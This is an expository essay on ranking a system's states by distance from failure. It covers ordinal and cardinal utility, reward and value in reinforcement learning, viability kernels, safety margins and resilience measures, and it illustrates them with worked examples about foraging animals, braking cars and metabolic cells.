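# Ranking States by Distance from Failure: Ordinal Value, Reward Functions and Utility

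## Orders, scales, and the difference between reward, value and utility

A ranking of states orders a system's possible conditions from worse to better, but need not specify how much better one is than another. Distance from failure is one way to rank them. For example, a firm with enough cash for two years is farther from bankruptcy than a firm with enough for two months. Economists call such rankings preferences and represent them with utility functions. Control engineers use safety margins. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions to take from a numerical reward, uses rewards and values. In all these fields a larger number means "better", but the numbers differ in what they mean and in how much of them is arbitrary.

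Suppose an animal's energy reserve is a whole number from 0 to 4. At 0 it is dead. At 4 it has enough fat to last the winter and is permanently safe. In between it forages, and its reserve rises or falls each day. The reserve is the whole state, meaning that it describes everything relevant to the decision problem. Reserve 3 seems better than 2, and 2 better than 1, because each is one unit farther from death. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each add one unit of fat, but they may not be worth the same amount. A unit might matter a great deal to a starving animal and little to a well-fed one, or the units closest to safety might matter most.

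### What an order fixes

The notation $x \succeq y$ means that x is at least as good as y. The ranking is complete if, for any two states x and y, $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$. Both hold if the states are equally good. The ranking is transitive if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$ imply $x \succeq z$.

Completeness and transitivity can each fail in practice. In *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (2017), two scores describe a patient's condition, and smaller is better on both. The only requirement on the patient's utility at the end of treatment is that it be at least as large when one score is better and the other unchanged. This does not rank two patients who each do better than the other on one score, so the order it imposes is incomplete. For transitivity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example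 of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. An observer who cannot tell reserve 1 from 2, or 2 from 3, but can tell 1 from 3, is in the same position.

Where both conditions hold and the states are finite in number, a numerical representation always exists. Let $u(x)$ be the number of states that $x$ is at least as good as, itself included. Then $x \succeq y$ exactly when $u(x) \geq u(y)$. For the animal this gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for reserves 0 to 4. (With infinitely many states one needs a further condition. Rank the points of a plane by their first coordinate and use the second only to break ties: the ranking is complete and transitive, and no real-valued function represents it.)

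Replacing each $u(x)$ with $\varphi(u(x))$, where $\varphi$ is any strictly increasing function, leaves the order unchanged. Reserves of 1, 2 and 3 can therefore be assigned the numbers 1, 2, 3, or 1, 4, 5, or 1, 2, 5. The steps between consecutive numbers are equal in the first case, the first step is larger in the second, and the second step is larger in the third. The order alone gives no reason to prefer any of these assignments.

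Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which transformations of the numbers preserve the information they carry. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any transformation that preserves order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, allows only changes of the form $x' = ax + b$ with $a > 0$, such as the conversion to Fahrenheit. No change of this form turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 4, 5, because sending 1 to 1 and 2 to 4 requires $x' = 3x - 2$, which sends 3 to 7. These changes keep differences in proportion, so differences can be compared, and "cardinal" is used below in this sense. A ratio scale, such as length, also fixes the zero, so only the unit can change.

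Grams of fat form a ratio scale, so the animal at reserve 2 has twice the fat of the animal at reserve 1. But it is not necessarily twice as well off, and equal increases in fat are not necessarily equally good. A distance from failure can therefore be cardinal as a physical measure but only ordinal as a measure of how good the state is.

The difference matters when averaging. Suppose one pair of animals has reserves at levels 1 and 3, and another pair has both at level 2. If the three levels count as 1, 2 and 3, both pairs have a mean of 2. If they count as 1, 4 and 5, the even pair has the higher mean, 4 against 3. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the uneven pair has the higher mean, 3 against 2. Stevens did not want to outlaw averages of rank numbers, since they are often useful in practice, but he pointed out that they are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

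### How economists came to have two kinds of utility

The economists of the 1870s thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that it could not be measured accurately and that economists should limit themselves to comparisons of more and less. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and argued for excluding cardinal utility altogether. Ten years later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought back cardinal utility by deriving it from choices between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Under certain conditions, these choices determine the utility of every outcome once a zero and a unit are chosen.

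That usual account is slightly too simple. *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis, 1909-1944* (Moscati, 2013) shows that the present notion of cardinal utility took shape during the ordinal revolution, not before it. According to *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, Lenfant's review of Moscati's later book on the subject, the early writers had a stronger notion in mind. They thought of utility as having a unit that one could count, as one counts metres, which implies a ratio scale. The same review credits Franz Alt with deriving cardinal utility in 1936 without lotteries. Alt started from rankings of transitions, such as "going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from C to D".

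There are at least two ways to give the animal's steps a size. We can compare the steps directly, as Alt did, or infer their sizes from the gambles someone would accept. These methods may not agree. Lenfant describes how economists argued after 1944 over whether the numbers inferred from gambles measure anything in the mind, and says that many came to treat them purely as tools for predicting choices.

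### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning instead starts with cardinal numbers chosen by the designer, and rankings follow from them. The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

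The agent cares about rewards to come as well as the next one. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the discounted return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \leq \gamma < 1,$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. The value function is the expected return from a state onward, under a given policy or under the best one:

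$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right], \qquad V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s).$$

Suppose the animal has only one way to forage, which raises or lowers its reserve by one with equal probability, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Give it a reward of 1 for each day that it ends alive. Death then has value 0, and safety has value $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Each value in between is an average over the two possible next days, for example

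$$V(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.9\,V(1)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.9\,V(3)\right).$$

Solving the three equations for reserves 1, 2 and 3 gives the upper row of values below. The lower row comes from a different reward function, which gives a reward of 1 only for each day that ends at reserve 4.

| Reserve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, reward for each day alive | 0 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 10 |
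| Value, reward for each day in safety | 0 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 10 |

The order is the same in both rows. With a reward for staying alive, the step from 1 to 2 is worth 2.9 and the step from 2 to 3 is worth 2.1, while a reward for safety swaps the two figures. The animal's order of states is compatible with either answer to the opening question, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what the animal's days are worth.

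### Three numbers that people confuse

Reward is received at a single step, while value is a forecast of the reward to come. In the upper row above, a day that ends at reserve 1 earns the same reward as a day that ends at reserve 3, although the value of reserve 1 is less than half that of reserve 3. Reward and value can even rank states in opposite orders. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a three-state model. A common state has reward 0, a middle state has reward −1, and a final state has a large reward $M$. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. From the middle state, the agent can stay or move on to the final state, which sends it back to the common state.

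Marklund and colleagues judge policies by long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, so "value" means the expected total of rewards above or below the best average. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the best policy always moves. One round takes an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, and it yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. The middle state has a reward 1 lower than the common state's, but its value is about 16.8 higher because it is one step from the large reward. An agent that received these values as its rewards would stay in the middle state forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible in the model. Mixing value into reward to any fixed degree, however small, has the same result once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

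Utility represents preferences. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), the preferences are over lotteries, and a utility function is any function that gives one lottery at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent finds the first at least as good. One advantage of this approach, according to the paper, is that people can say what they want without knowing how the environment works. Value, however, depends on the environment. If food becomes scarcer, the values at reserves 1, 2 and 3 fall, though nobody's preferences have changed.

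Writers sometimes use "reward", "value" and "utility" interchangeably. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use the phrase "a value or utility function" for a single concept. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes treating a person's reward function as a utility function in another notation, because this blurs the difference between what people want for its own sake and what they want for the sake of something else. The overlap has historical roots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the future reward that learning algorithms estimate as a descendant of utility, adapted to cover a future period.

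An agent that maximizes expected return behaves exactly as if the return of a whole history, meaning a sequence of states and actions, were the utility of that history. Value is then the expected utility of continuing from a given state. A reward is only one term in the sum that makes up the return, so it is a mistake to call the reward of a single state its utility.

Once the values have been computed, the agent may need only their order. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about action values, the expected returns of each action in a state. They are cardinal by definition, but the ones that algorithms learn often work as an ordinal utility. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will pick the same one after any order-preserving rescaling of the final list. But the averaging that produced the list depends on more than order. In the equation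 for $V(2)$, rescaling $V(1)$ and $V(3)$ unevenly changes the result.

### Failure, and states that cannot escape it

Distance from failure presupposes a definition of failure. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, begin with a failure set $F$, the states that the system should never visit and that it cannot leave once it has entered. For the animal, $F = \{0\}$. Steering clear of $F$ one step at a time is not enough, because some states outside $F$ lead into it whatever the controller does. Control theorists therefore define the viability kernel, the states from which some policy avoids failure for all time:

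$$K = \{\, s : \text{there is a policy } \pi \text{ with } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \geq 0, \text{ starting from } s_0 = s \,\}.$$

A doomed state is one outside both $K$ and $F$. The system has not failed, but it can no longer avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues call the set of failed and doomed states the "unviability kernel", and note that a trajectory that leaves $K$ fails within finite time.

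In a version of the example without chance, an animal with a reserve below 4 loses one unit of fat each day before it can eat, whether it walks or rests, and a meal then restores two. From reserve 2 it drops to 1, eats, and ends the day at 3. From reserve 1 it drops to 0 and dies before the meal. The viability kernel is therefore $\{2, 3, 4\}$, and reserve 1 is doomed. Raising the reserve from 1 to 2 now saves the animal, but raising it from 2 to 3 doesn't affect whether it survives.

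Massiani and colleagues work with deterministic systems, and the boundary is less clear in random ones. In the version where each day is a coin toss, no policy guarantees survival from reserve 1, 2 or 3, so none of these states belongs to the kernel if "avoids" means "avoids for certain". But death is not certain from any of them either, so calling them doomed would be misleading. The useful quantity is then the survival probability, the chance of avoiding failure over a stated period or until the animal reaches safety.

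A safety margin is a number $g(s)$ that grows as state $s$ lies farther from failure by some chosen measure, and several measures are in use. Even the simplest one, units of fat above death, gives a different ranking from reward or value. In the version without chance, with the reward for each day alive and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, the numbers are these:

| Reserve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
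| Reward for a day that ends here | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value from here onward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety margin in units of fat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

"A ranking of states" can mean an order by reward, by value or by safety margin. By reward, the doomed animal at reserve 1 ties with the safe one at 4. By value, it ties with the dead one. By safety margin, it ranks above the dead animal and below all the others, and in this order the step across the edge of the viability kernel is no different from any other. The margin is a fact about the animal's body, whereas a preference, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, is somebody's evaluation, so the claim that a larger margin is better needs a separate argument.

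## Ways to measure how far a state is from failure

Measuring an animal's fat reserves doesn't show whether it can still save itself. The same problem is easier to calculate for a car driving towards a wall. This example also shows that "farther from failure" has several meanings, and the same states can rank differently depending on which one is used.

### Three cars and a wall

Suppose a car's brakes can take at most 5 m/s off its speed each second. The state is the pair $(d, v)$, the distance to the wall in metres and the speed in metres per second, and failure means reaching the wall while still moving. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed $v$ travels $v^2/10$ metres before it stops. The viability kernel therefore contains the states with $d \geq v^2/10$, and the stopping margin is

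$$m(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

Car A is 30 m from a wall, moving towards it at 20 m/s, and needs 40 m to stop. Car B is 10 m from the wall, moving at 5 m/s, and needs 2.5 m. A is farther from the wall but can no longer avoid it. Even under full braking, it hits the wall after two seconds at 10 m/s, while B can still stop in time. The stopping margin, which is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, is therefore a better guide here than distance alone, because it ranks B (+7.5 m) above A (−10 m).

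The stopping margin is not necessarily the right measure, nor is distance necessarily a bad one. A third car, C, is 40 m away at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 m to stop. Both B and C can stop, so the viability kernel does not separate them.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall | 30 m | 10 m | 40 m |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Stopping margin | −10 m | 7.5 m | 17.5 m |
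| Time to the wall at constant speed | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.7 s |
| Time left before full braking must begin | none | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Extra speed that still allows a stop | none | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Share of braking power the car can lose | none | 75% | 44% |

The last row compares the available deceleration of 5 m/s² with the deceleration needed to stop just in time, $v^2/2d$, which is 1.25 m/s² for B and 2.8 m/s² for C. C has the larger stopping margin, B can wait longer before braking and can lose more of its brakes, and the two tie on extra speed. All the rows are valid measures, but they cover different mishaps: the wall is nearer than the driver thought, the driver looks away, another car pushes from behind, or the brakes fade.

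### Distance, time and probability

Write $\|s - x\|$ for the distance between two states under some chosen rule. The geometric distance to failure, and the distance to the edge of the viability kernel $K$, are then

$$d_F(s) = \inf_{x \in F} \|s - x\|, \qquad d_K(s) = \inf_{x \notin K} \|s - x\|.$$

Every failed state lies outside $K$, so $d_K(s)$ is never larger than $d_F(s)$. Geometric distance can therefore overstate how much room is left, but never understate it. Because $d_K$ is zero for both failed and doomed states, car A gets the same value as a wreck. A signed version is negative for doomed states, and its magnitude grows with their distance from the kernel. The stopping margin is a signed distance measured only along the distance axis, with speed held fixed.

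A state can even have a geometric distance of zero and be in no danger. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) model organisms with differential equations and limits on their variables. The limits form a boundary around the states in which the organism is alive, an idea that goes back to the cybernetician Ross Ashby. In these models an organism dies only if it is at the boundary and moving outwards. An organism at the boundary and moving inwards recovers, while one deep inside may already be on a path that leads out. To find the states that separate survival from death, McShaffrey and Beer look for points where an organism's path just touches the boundary and the organism then survives, and trace those paths backwards in time.

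Time to failure, $t_F(s)$, is the time at which the path from $s$ first enters $F$, or infinity if it never does. It depends on the policy. For example, Car A's time to failure is 1.5 seconds at constant speed and 2 seconds under full braking. Under a policy that avoids failure wherever it can, every viable state has an infinite time to failure, so the measure ranks the states from which failure is unavoidable but can't distinguish between viable ones.

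This ranking depends only on the order of the times to failure. In their work on safe value functions, Massiani and colleagues define a discounted risk that equals $e^{-t_F/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly the future is discounted. For car A under full braking, this risk is 0.14 if $\tau$ is 1 second and 0.82 if $\tau$ is 10 seconds. Every choice of $\tau$ still ranks the states in the same order, because the risk always falls as the time to failure grows.

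If chance affects the system, the survival probability over $T$ steps under the best policy is

$$p_T(s) = \max_{\pi} P_{\pi}\left(s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \leq T \mid s_0 = s\right).$$

How survival probability ranks cars B and C depends on what is random. If only the braking power is uncertain, B is at least as likely to stop as C whatever the probabilities are, because B survives every loss of braking that C survives. If both drivers instead misjudge the distance to the wall by the same random error, C is at least as likely to stop as B. Using survival probability to settle the disagreement in the table therefore requires specifying how likely each mishap is.

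### The largest disturbance a system can absorb

Engineers often have no such probabilities and ask how bad a disturbance would have to be. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* uses a version of the viability kernel that suits this question. In that 2017 paper, a state belongs to the robust viability kernel if at least one strategy keeps the system within its limits for every scenario in a given set of uncertainties. A larger set of scenarios can only shrink the kernel. So let $K_r$ be the robust kernel for all disturbances up to size $r$, and define

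$$R(s) = \sup\{\, r : s \in K_r \,\}.$$

This measure is the size of the largest disturbance the system can undergo, starting from $s$, and still avoid failure. The last two rows of the car table are examples, one for a push and one for brake failure.

Brake failure changes a parameter of the system, not the car's position or speed. For changes like this, *Computing Safety Margins of Parameterized Nonlinear Systems for Vulnerability Assessment* (2025) fixes a disturbance and defines the safety margin as the distance from the current parameter values to the "recovery boundary", where the system can no longer recover from that disturbance. For car B, the parameter is the available deceleration, now 5 m/s², and the boundary is at 1.25 m/s². The boundary is intractable to compute when there are many parameters, so the paper uses the sensitivity of the system's path to its parameters. This sensitivity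 should be small near a stable resting state and grow without limit near the boundary.

*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) collects measures of how well a system that returns to normal by itself withstands disturbances. The condition into which such a system settles is called an attractor, and the set of starting states from which it settles there is the attractor's basin of attraction. The minimal critical shock is the shortest distance from the attractor to a state from which the system does not return. Basin stability is the probability that the system returns from a randomly drawn state. Calculating the minimal critical shock requires a metric (a rule for distances between states), while basin stability requires a probability distribution over disturbances.

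Basin size and the smallest push that causes failure can rank states differently. Lundström (2017) illustrates this in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* with three balls at rest on three stands. The stands have the same shape close to the ball, so any measure based on tiny pushes ranks them equal. The first stand has the largest basin and the second has the smallest. But the third ball sits close to one edge of its basin, so a smaller push can knock it off than the second ball would need. The third ball therefore ranks above the second by basin size but below it by the smallest push that causes failure.

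Lundström estimates both measures from one set of simulations, which start from many different disturbed states. The share of runs that return to the basin's stable state gives an estimate of the basin's size. The distance to the nearest starting point that does not return gives an estimate of the smallest push that causes failure. This second estimate can only be too high, since a finite sample may miss the most dangerous direction.

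*From Flows to Maps* (2026) studies the "intensity of attraction", which is how strong a persistent disturbance must be to force a system out of its basin. This differs from the size of a single push needed to do so, and it is not determined by how fast the system recovers from a small displacement. It is measured as a rate, such as metres per second, in continuous-time models and as a displacement per step in models that move in steps.

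### Counting the actions that are still safe

A state may also count as close to failure because it leaves the controller little room for error in its next action. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compared two simple models of a running leg, one with an ordinary spring and one with a segmented leg and a spring in the joint. The state is the height of the body at the top of each hop, relative to the total energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. Failure means hitting the ground or reversing direction. On an 800 by 800 grid of states and actions, both models had the same viability kernel, but the segmented leg had a much larger set of actions that kept the state inside it. Ranking the two designs by the kernel alone would therefore miss that the segmented leg tolerates much more error in the landing angle.

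Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, turned this idea into a number for each state. Let $s'$ be the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The safety measure is the quantity of actions that keep the system viable:

$$\Lambda(s) = \text{size of } \{\, a : s' \in K \,\} \quad \text{for } s \in K,$$

and it is zero outside the kernel. If the actions are separate options, "size" means their number. If they form a continuum, it means length or volume.

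The paper's toy example is a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. At each step the ship can fall freely or use one of two levels of thrust. In state 5 it has crashed, so $F = \{5\}$, and the viability kernel is $\{1, 2, 3\}$. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but no sequence of actions prevents the crash, so $\Lambda(4) = 0$. In state 3 exactly one action avoids failure, so $\Lambda(3) = 1$. The ship can't get from state 3 back to state 1 or 2, so the safe action must keep it in state 3, where it can stay indefinitely.

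The measure depends on how often the controller chooses. Suppose the drivers of cars B and C pick a braking force between 0 and 5 m/s² and hold it for two seconds, or until the car stops. Any force from 0.7 up keeps B viable, a range of 4.3, while C needs at least 1.7, a range of 3.3, so B ranks higher. If they choose once a second instead, both can coast for the first second and still stop, so both score the full 5.

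Designers rarely have the table of transitions needed to calculate $\Lambda$, so Heim and colleagues also learned it by trial and error. After each action, their algorithm receives the new state and whether the system failed. The action scores 0 if the system failed, and otherwise scores the current estimate of $\Lambda$ at the new state. With enough trials, the zeros spread backwards, first to states where every action fails immediately, then to states where every action leads to one of those. The estimate therefore marks doomed states, even though the only direct signal is failure itself. To limit failures, the algorithm tracks its uncertainty and tries the most uncertain action among those that are probably safe.

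They tested the algorithm in two simulations. In a continuous version of the spaceship problem, they gave it a deliberately poor first guess of the viable set, most of which lay outside the true one. After 250 samples the estimate had nearly converged to the true set, with a failure rate of 8%. In the second test, a running model with an ordinary spring, the algorithm found most of the viable set after 500 samples, again with 8% failures. Here a graded measure was more useful than a plain division into viable and doomed. Where $\Lambda$ shrank gradually towards the edge of the viable set, the algorithm could infer the edge with few or no failures, but it had to fail repeatedly to find one edge where $\Lambda$ dropped abruptly. Both problems have only one state variable and one action variable, and the method does not guarantee safety until the estimate has converged.

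### Keeping future options open

The safety measure covers only one step ahead, so it does not ensure that a system can keep a safety level it has reached. For example, a state may have two viable actions that both lead to a state with only one viable action. Heim and colleagues nevertheless state that the system can keep its safety level indefinitely.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, look at the actions available over the whole future. They use entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

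$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

With $n$ actions to choose from, entropy is at most $\ln n$, and it reaches this maximum when all $n$ are equally likely. A policy that never leaves the viability kernel can choose only among the viable actions, so in state $s$ its entropy is at most $\ln \Lambda(s)$. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, a standard technique, adds entropy to the reward at every step:

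$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right].$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight given to entropy. Researchers usually add the entropy term to make an agent explore during training. Massiani and colleagues argue that it also steers the finished policy away from failure, because states with few viable actions allow little entropy.

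In the simplest experiment, an agent crosses a grid past a cliff. A fence blocks moves over the edge, so the agent has three available actions in squares beside the cliff and four elsewhere. It can therefore collect at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ of entropy per step beside the cliff and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ elsewhere. Two squares from the cliff, the agent also loses some entropy, because it has a reason to avoid the move that brings it closer and so spreads its choices less evenly. This effect fades with distance. At higher temperatures, the agent kept farther from the cliff and took longer to reach its target.

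The other two experiments used simulated machines and replaced the fence with a penalty for failure. One machine was a pendulum balanced upright, which fails if it tips more than 90° to either side. The reward favoured a lean of 40°, which the motor is too weak to hold. At higher temperatures, the agent learned to hold the pendulum closer to upright. The researchers trained the agent without noise, then tested it by having it take its most likely action at each step, with random errors added. With errors of up to half the motor's maximum, it avoided failure in 16% of runs at temperature 0.1, 96% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.5. With errors of up to the motor's full maximum, the figures were 0%, 0% and 42%. Each figure is an average over 25 trained agents, with 100 runs per agent.

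The results for a one-legged hopping robot were less consistent. With errors of up to half the maximum control, avoidance rose from 31% at temperature 0.1 to 92% at 0.8, but fell back to 83% at 1.0, and it varied widely between training runs. Some agents trained at high temperature had learned to stand still, which leaves plenty of safe actions available, instead of hopping as intended. The link between entropy and robustness rests on experiments like these, since the paper leaves a precise theory to future work.

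In an appendix, Massiani and colleagues explain why they use entropy instead of adding up the 2019 safety measure along a path. An action counts as viable even if it leads to a state with hardly any options left, so a path whose states offer many such actions can score as well as a path with real room for error. Entropy avoids this because it counts only the actions the policy has some probability of taking. They call one policy more robust than another only if its expected total discounted entropy is at least as high from every viable state. If each policy has a higher total from some states, the definition does not rank them.

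### What each measure requires

All these measures assume a description of how the system moves and a failure set. Beyond that they need different things.

| Measure | What it needs in addition |
|---|---|
| Failed, doomed or viable | Nothing |
| Time to failure | A policy and an order of times |
| Largest disturbance | An order of disturbances from smaller to larger |
| Distance to the failure set or to the kernel's edge | A metric on states |
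| Volume of viable actions | A way to count actions or measure their volume |
| Survival probability | Probabilities of the possible next states, and a period |

States can be ranked by the largest disturbance they can withstand. If there is only one kind of disturbance, this requires only that disturbances can be ordered by size. For example, if car B can withstand every loss of braking that car C can, and some larger ones, B ranks higher, whether the loss is measured as a percentage or in a mechanic's grades of wear. If a disturbance can change two things at once, such as position and speed, ordering each one separately is not enough, because someone also has to decide which combinations are larger.

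A volume of actions has a similar weakness. The figures of 4.3 and 3.3 for cars B and C count each extra m/s² of braking as the same amount of action. If the driver controls a pedal that brakes weakly at first and then sharply, equal pedal movements produce unequal changes in braking. Measuring action by pedal movement would therefore change the volumes, and for other states it could reverse the ranking. Counting separate actions avoids this problem, although the designer still decides what counts as one action.

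As with action values, a ranking uses only the order of the finished numbers, but calculating them takes the metric or the probabilities.

### Units, and limits on both sides

A metric is hard to choose when the state has variables of different kinds, because changing the units of one variable can reverse the ranking. Suppose an animal dies if its energy reserve runs out or its body temperature falls to a lethal level, and its distance to failure is the distance to the nearer limit. Animal X is 2 units of fat and 6 degrees from these limits, and animal Y is 4 units and 3 degrees away. If one unit of fat counts the same as one degree, X is at distance 2 and Y at distance 3, so Y ranks as safer. If we measure fat in units half as large, X is 4 units and 6 degrees away and Y is 8 units and 3 degrees away. The distances are then 4 and 3, so X ranks as safer.

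Morr and colleagues use straight-line distance, but say it may not suit systems whose variables are of different kinds. For those systems, they suggest weighting the variables. Lundström considers straight-line distance seldom justified because in a mechanical system, for example, it compares displacements with velocities. He suggests measuring a disturbance by the energy it takes or, for animal populations, by its size relative to the original population.

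Energy works well as a measure for the cars. Per kilogram, the brakes can absorb $5d$ joules before the wall, and the car has $v^2/2$ joules of kinetic energy. The difference is five times the stopping margin, so it ranks the cars in the same order. This puts distance and speed on a common scale, but it does not make the stopping margin the right measure for a driver worried about fading brakes.

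Even without a common scale, one state can be ranked at least as safe as another if it is at least as far from every limit. This gives a partial order. An animal with 1 unit and 2 degrees to spare ranks below both X and Y, but X and Y are unranked relative to each other. The same approach works for the cars if more distance and less speed both count as safer. C is farther from the wall than A and slower, and it ranks as safer on every measure in the table. B and C are unranked, and their order depends on the measure. A and B are also unranked, but their dynamics determine which is safer, because only one of them can stop in time.

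The dynamics can also supply a common scale, time to failure. If both animals lose 1 unit of fat and 2 degrees a day, X starves in 2 days, before it would freeze, and Y freezes after a day and a half. X is then farther from failure in time, and changing the unit of fat doesn't affect this ranking. McShaffrey and Beer likewise use the equations to determine which limit an organism reaches first. They divide the boundary into segments, one for each cause of death, and sort the doomed states by the segment that their paths cross. The result depends on how the organism behaves, as does any time to failure.

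Even a single variable is hard to rank when it has both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an animal dies if its body temperature falls below 30 °C or rises above 42 °C. At 33 °C it is 3 degrees from the nearer limit and at 40 °C it is 2 degrees away, so by geometric distance 33 °C is safer than 40 °C, and 36 °C is safest. But this assumes that a degree near the cold limit is worth the same as a degree near the hot one. If the animal sheds heat easily but can barely warm itself, 40 °C may be safer than 33 °C. Without some assumption about how degrees near the two limits compare, the partial order ranks no two temperatures, because moving away from one limit always means moving towards the other.

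The pendulum in *Viability of Future Actions* also has limits at 90° to the left and right. Its mechanics are the same in both directions, so leans of 20° to the left and 20° to the right are equally far from failure. Heat and cold don't affect the animal symmetrically, so someone has to decide how many degrees of cold are as dangerous as one degree of heat.

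## Whether farther from failure means better

Someone who has settled how to measure distance from failure still has to explain why a greater distance is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* illustrates the gap with soft drinks. That a person has already had two Dr Peppers is a description, while the claim that this person shouldn't have another is about what to do. A stopping margin of 7.5 m is also only a description. The most direct argument from distance to "better" has three premises:

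1. Failure is bad for the system.
2. Other states are good or bad for the system only through their bearing on failure.
3. The farther a state lies from failure, the more favourable its bearing on failure.

If all three premises hold, a state farther from failure is better for the system. The weaker claim that it is better for surviving needs only the premise about distance, and it can be true even of a bridge, which has no interests. Calling the state better overall is a stronger claim, because what is good for a system may be bad for everyone else.

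### Where the badness of failure comes from

A machine's failure is usually bad for somebody other than the machine. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out that what counts as broken for a coffee machine depends on its designer and users. The same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. They think organisms are different because a living body constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself, and stops existing if the rebuilding stops. On their view, the conditions for continuing to exist are the organism's own norms, which no designer had to supply.

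David Hume's objection to any such view is that no description of how a thing is implies how it ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert answer by starting from what makes the thing's existence possible rather than from how it happens to be, an idea they find in Kant.

Their model reduces a cell to two quantities. $A$ is the concentration of the chemicals that make up its metabolism, and $F$ is the concentration of food. With their constants filled in, the metabolism changes at the rate

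$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.5\,F A^2 - 0.075\,A^3 - A.$$

The first term is the reaction that turns food into more $A$ and needs $A$ to proceed. The second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. The cell is dead when $A = 0$.

If food stays at 1.4, gains and losses balance at $A = 1.76$ and $A = 7.57$. A cell that starts above 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below it decays towards zero. If food stays below about 1.1, every cell dies, however much $A$ it has. Barandiaran and Egbert call a state viable if the cell survives with food held fixed, and precarious if the cell will die unless the food supply changes. In a terminal state, $A$ has fallen so low that no change in food can save the cell, for example because its membrane lets food in too slowly.

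Their viable region is therefore narrower than the viability kernel, whose definition allows the system to act. A precarious cell is inside the kernel if it can still swim to food in time, and doomed if it can't.

They measure how badly off a precarious cell is with a "normative field", which gives, for each precarious state, the smallest steady increase in food that returns the cell to the viable region before it becomes terminal. The calculation is easier if food rises in a single jump. At $F = 1$, cells with $A = 5$ and $A = 2$ are both dying, but the first needs a jump of about 0.1 and the second needs 0.3.

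Barandiaran and Egbert then let simulated cells move. Like the bacterium *E. coli*, the cells swim straight while food is increasing and turn at random when it decreases. A cell follows the norm if the effect of its movement correlates positively with the field. One cell was following the norm but died because it didn't reach enough food in time. Another moved against the norm twice but survived. Whether a cell follows the norm therefore depends on the effect of its movement, not on whether it survives.

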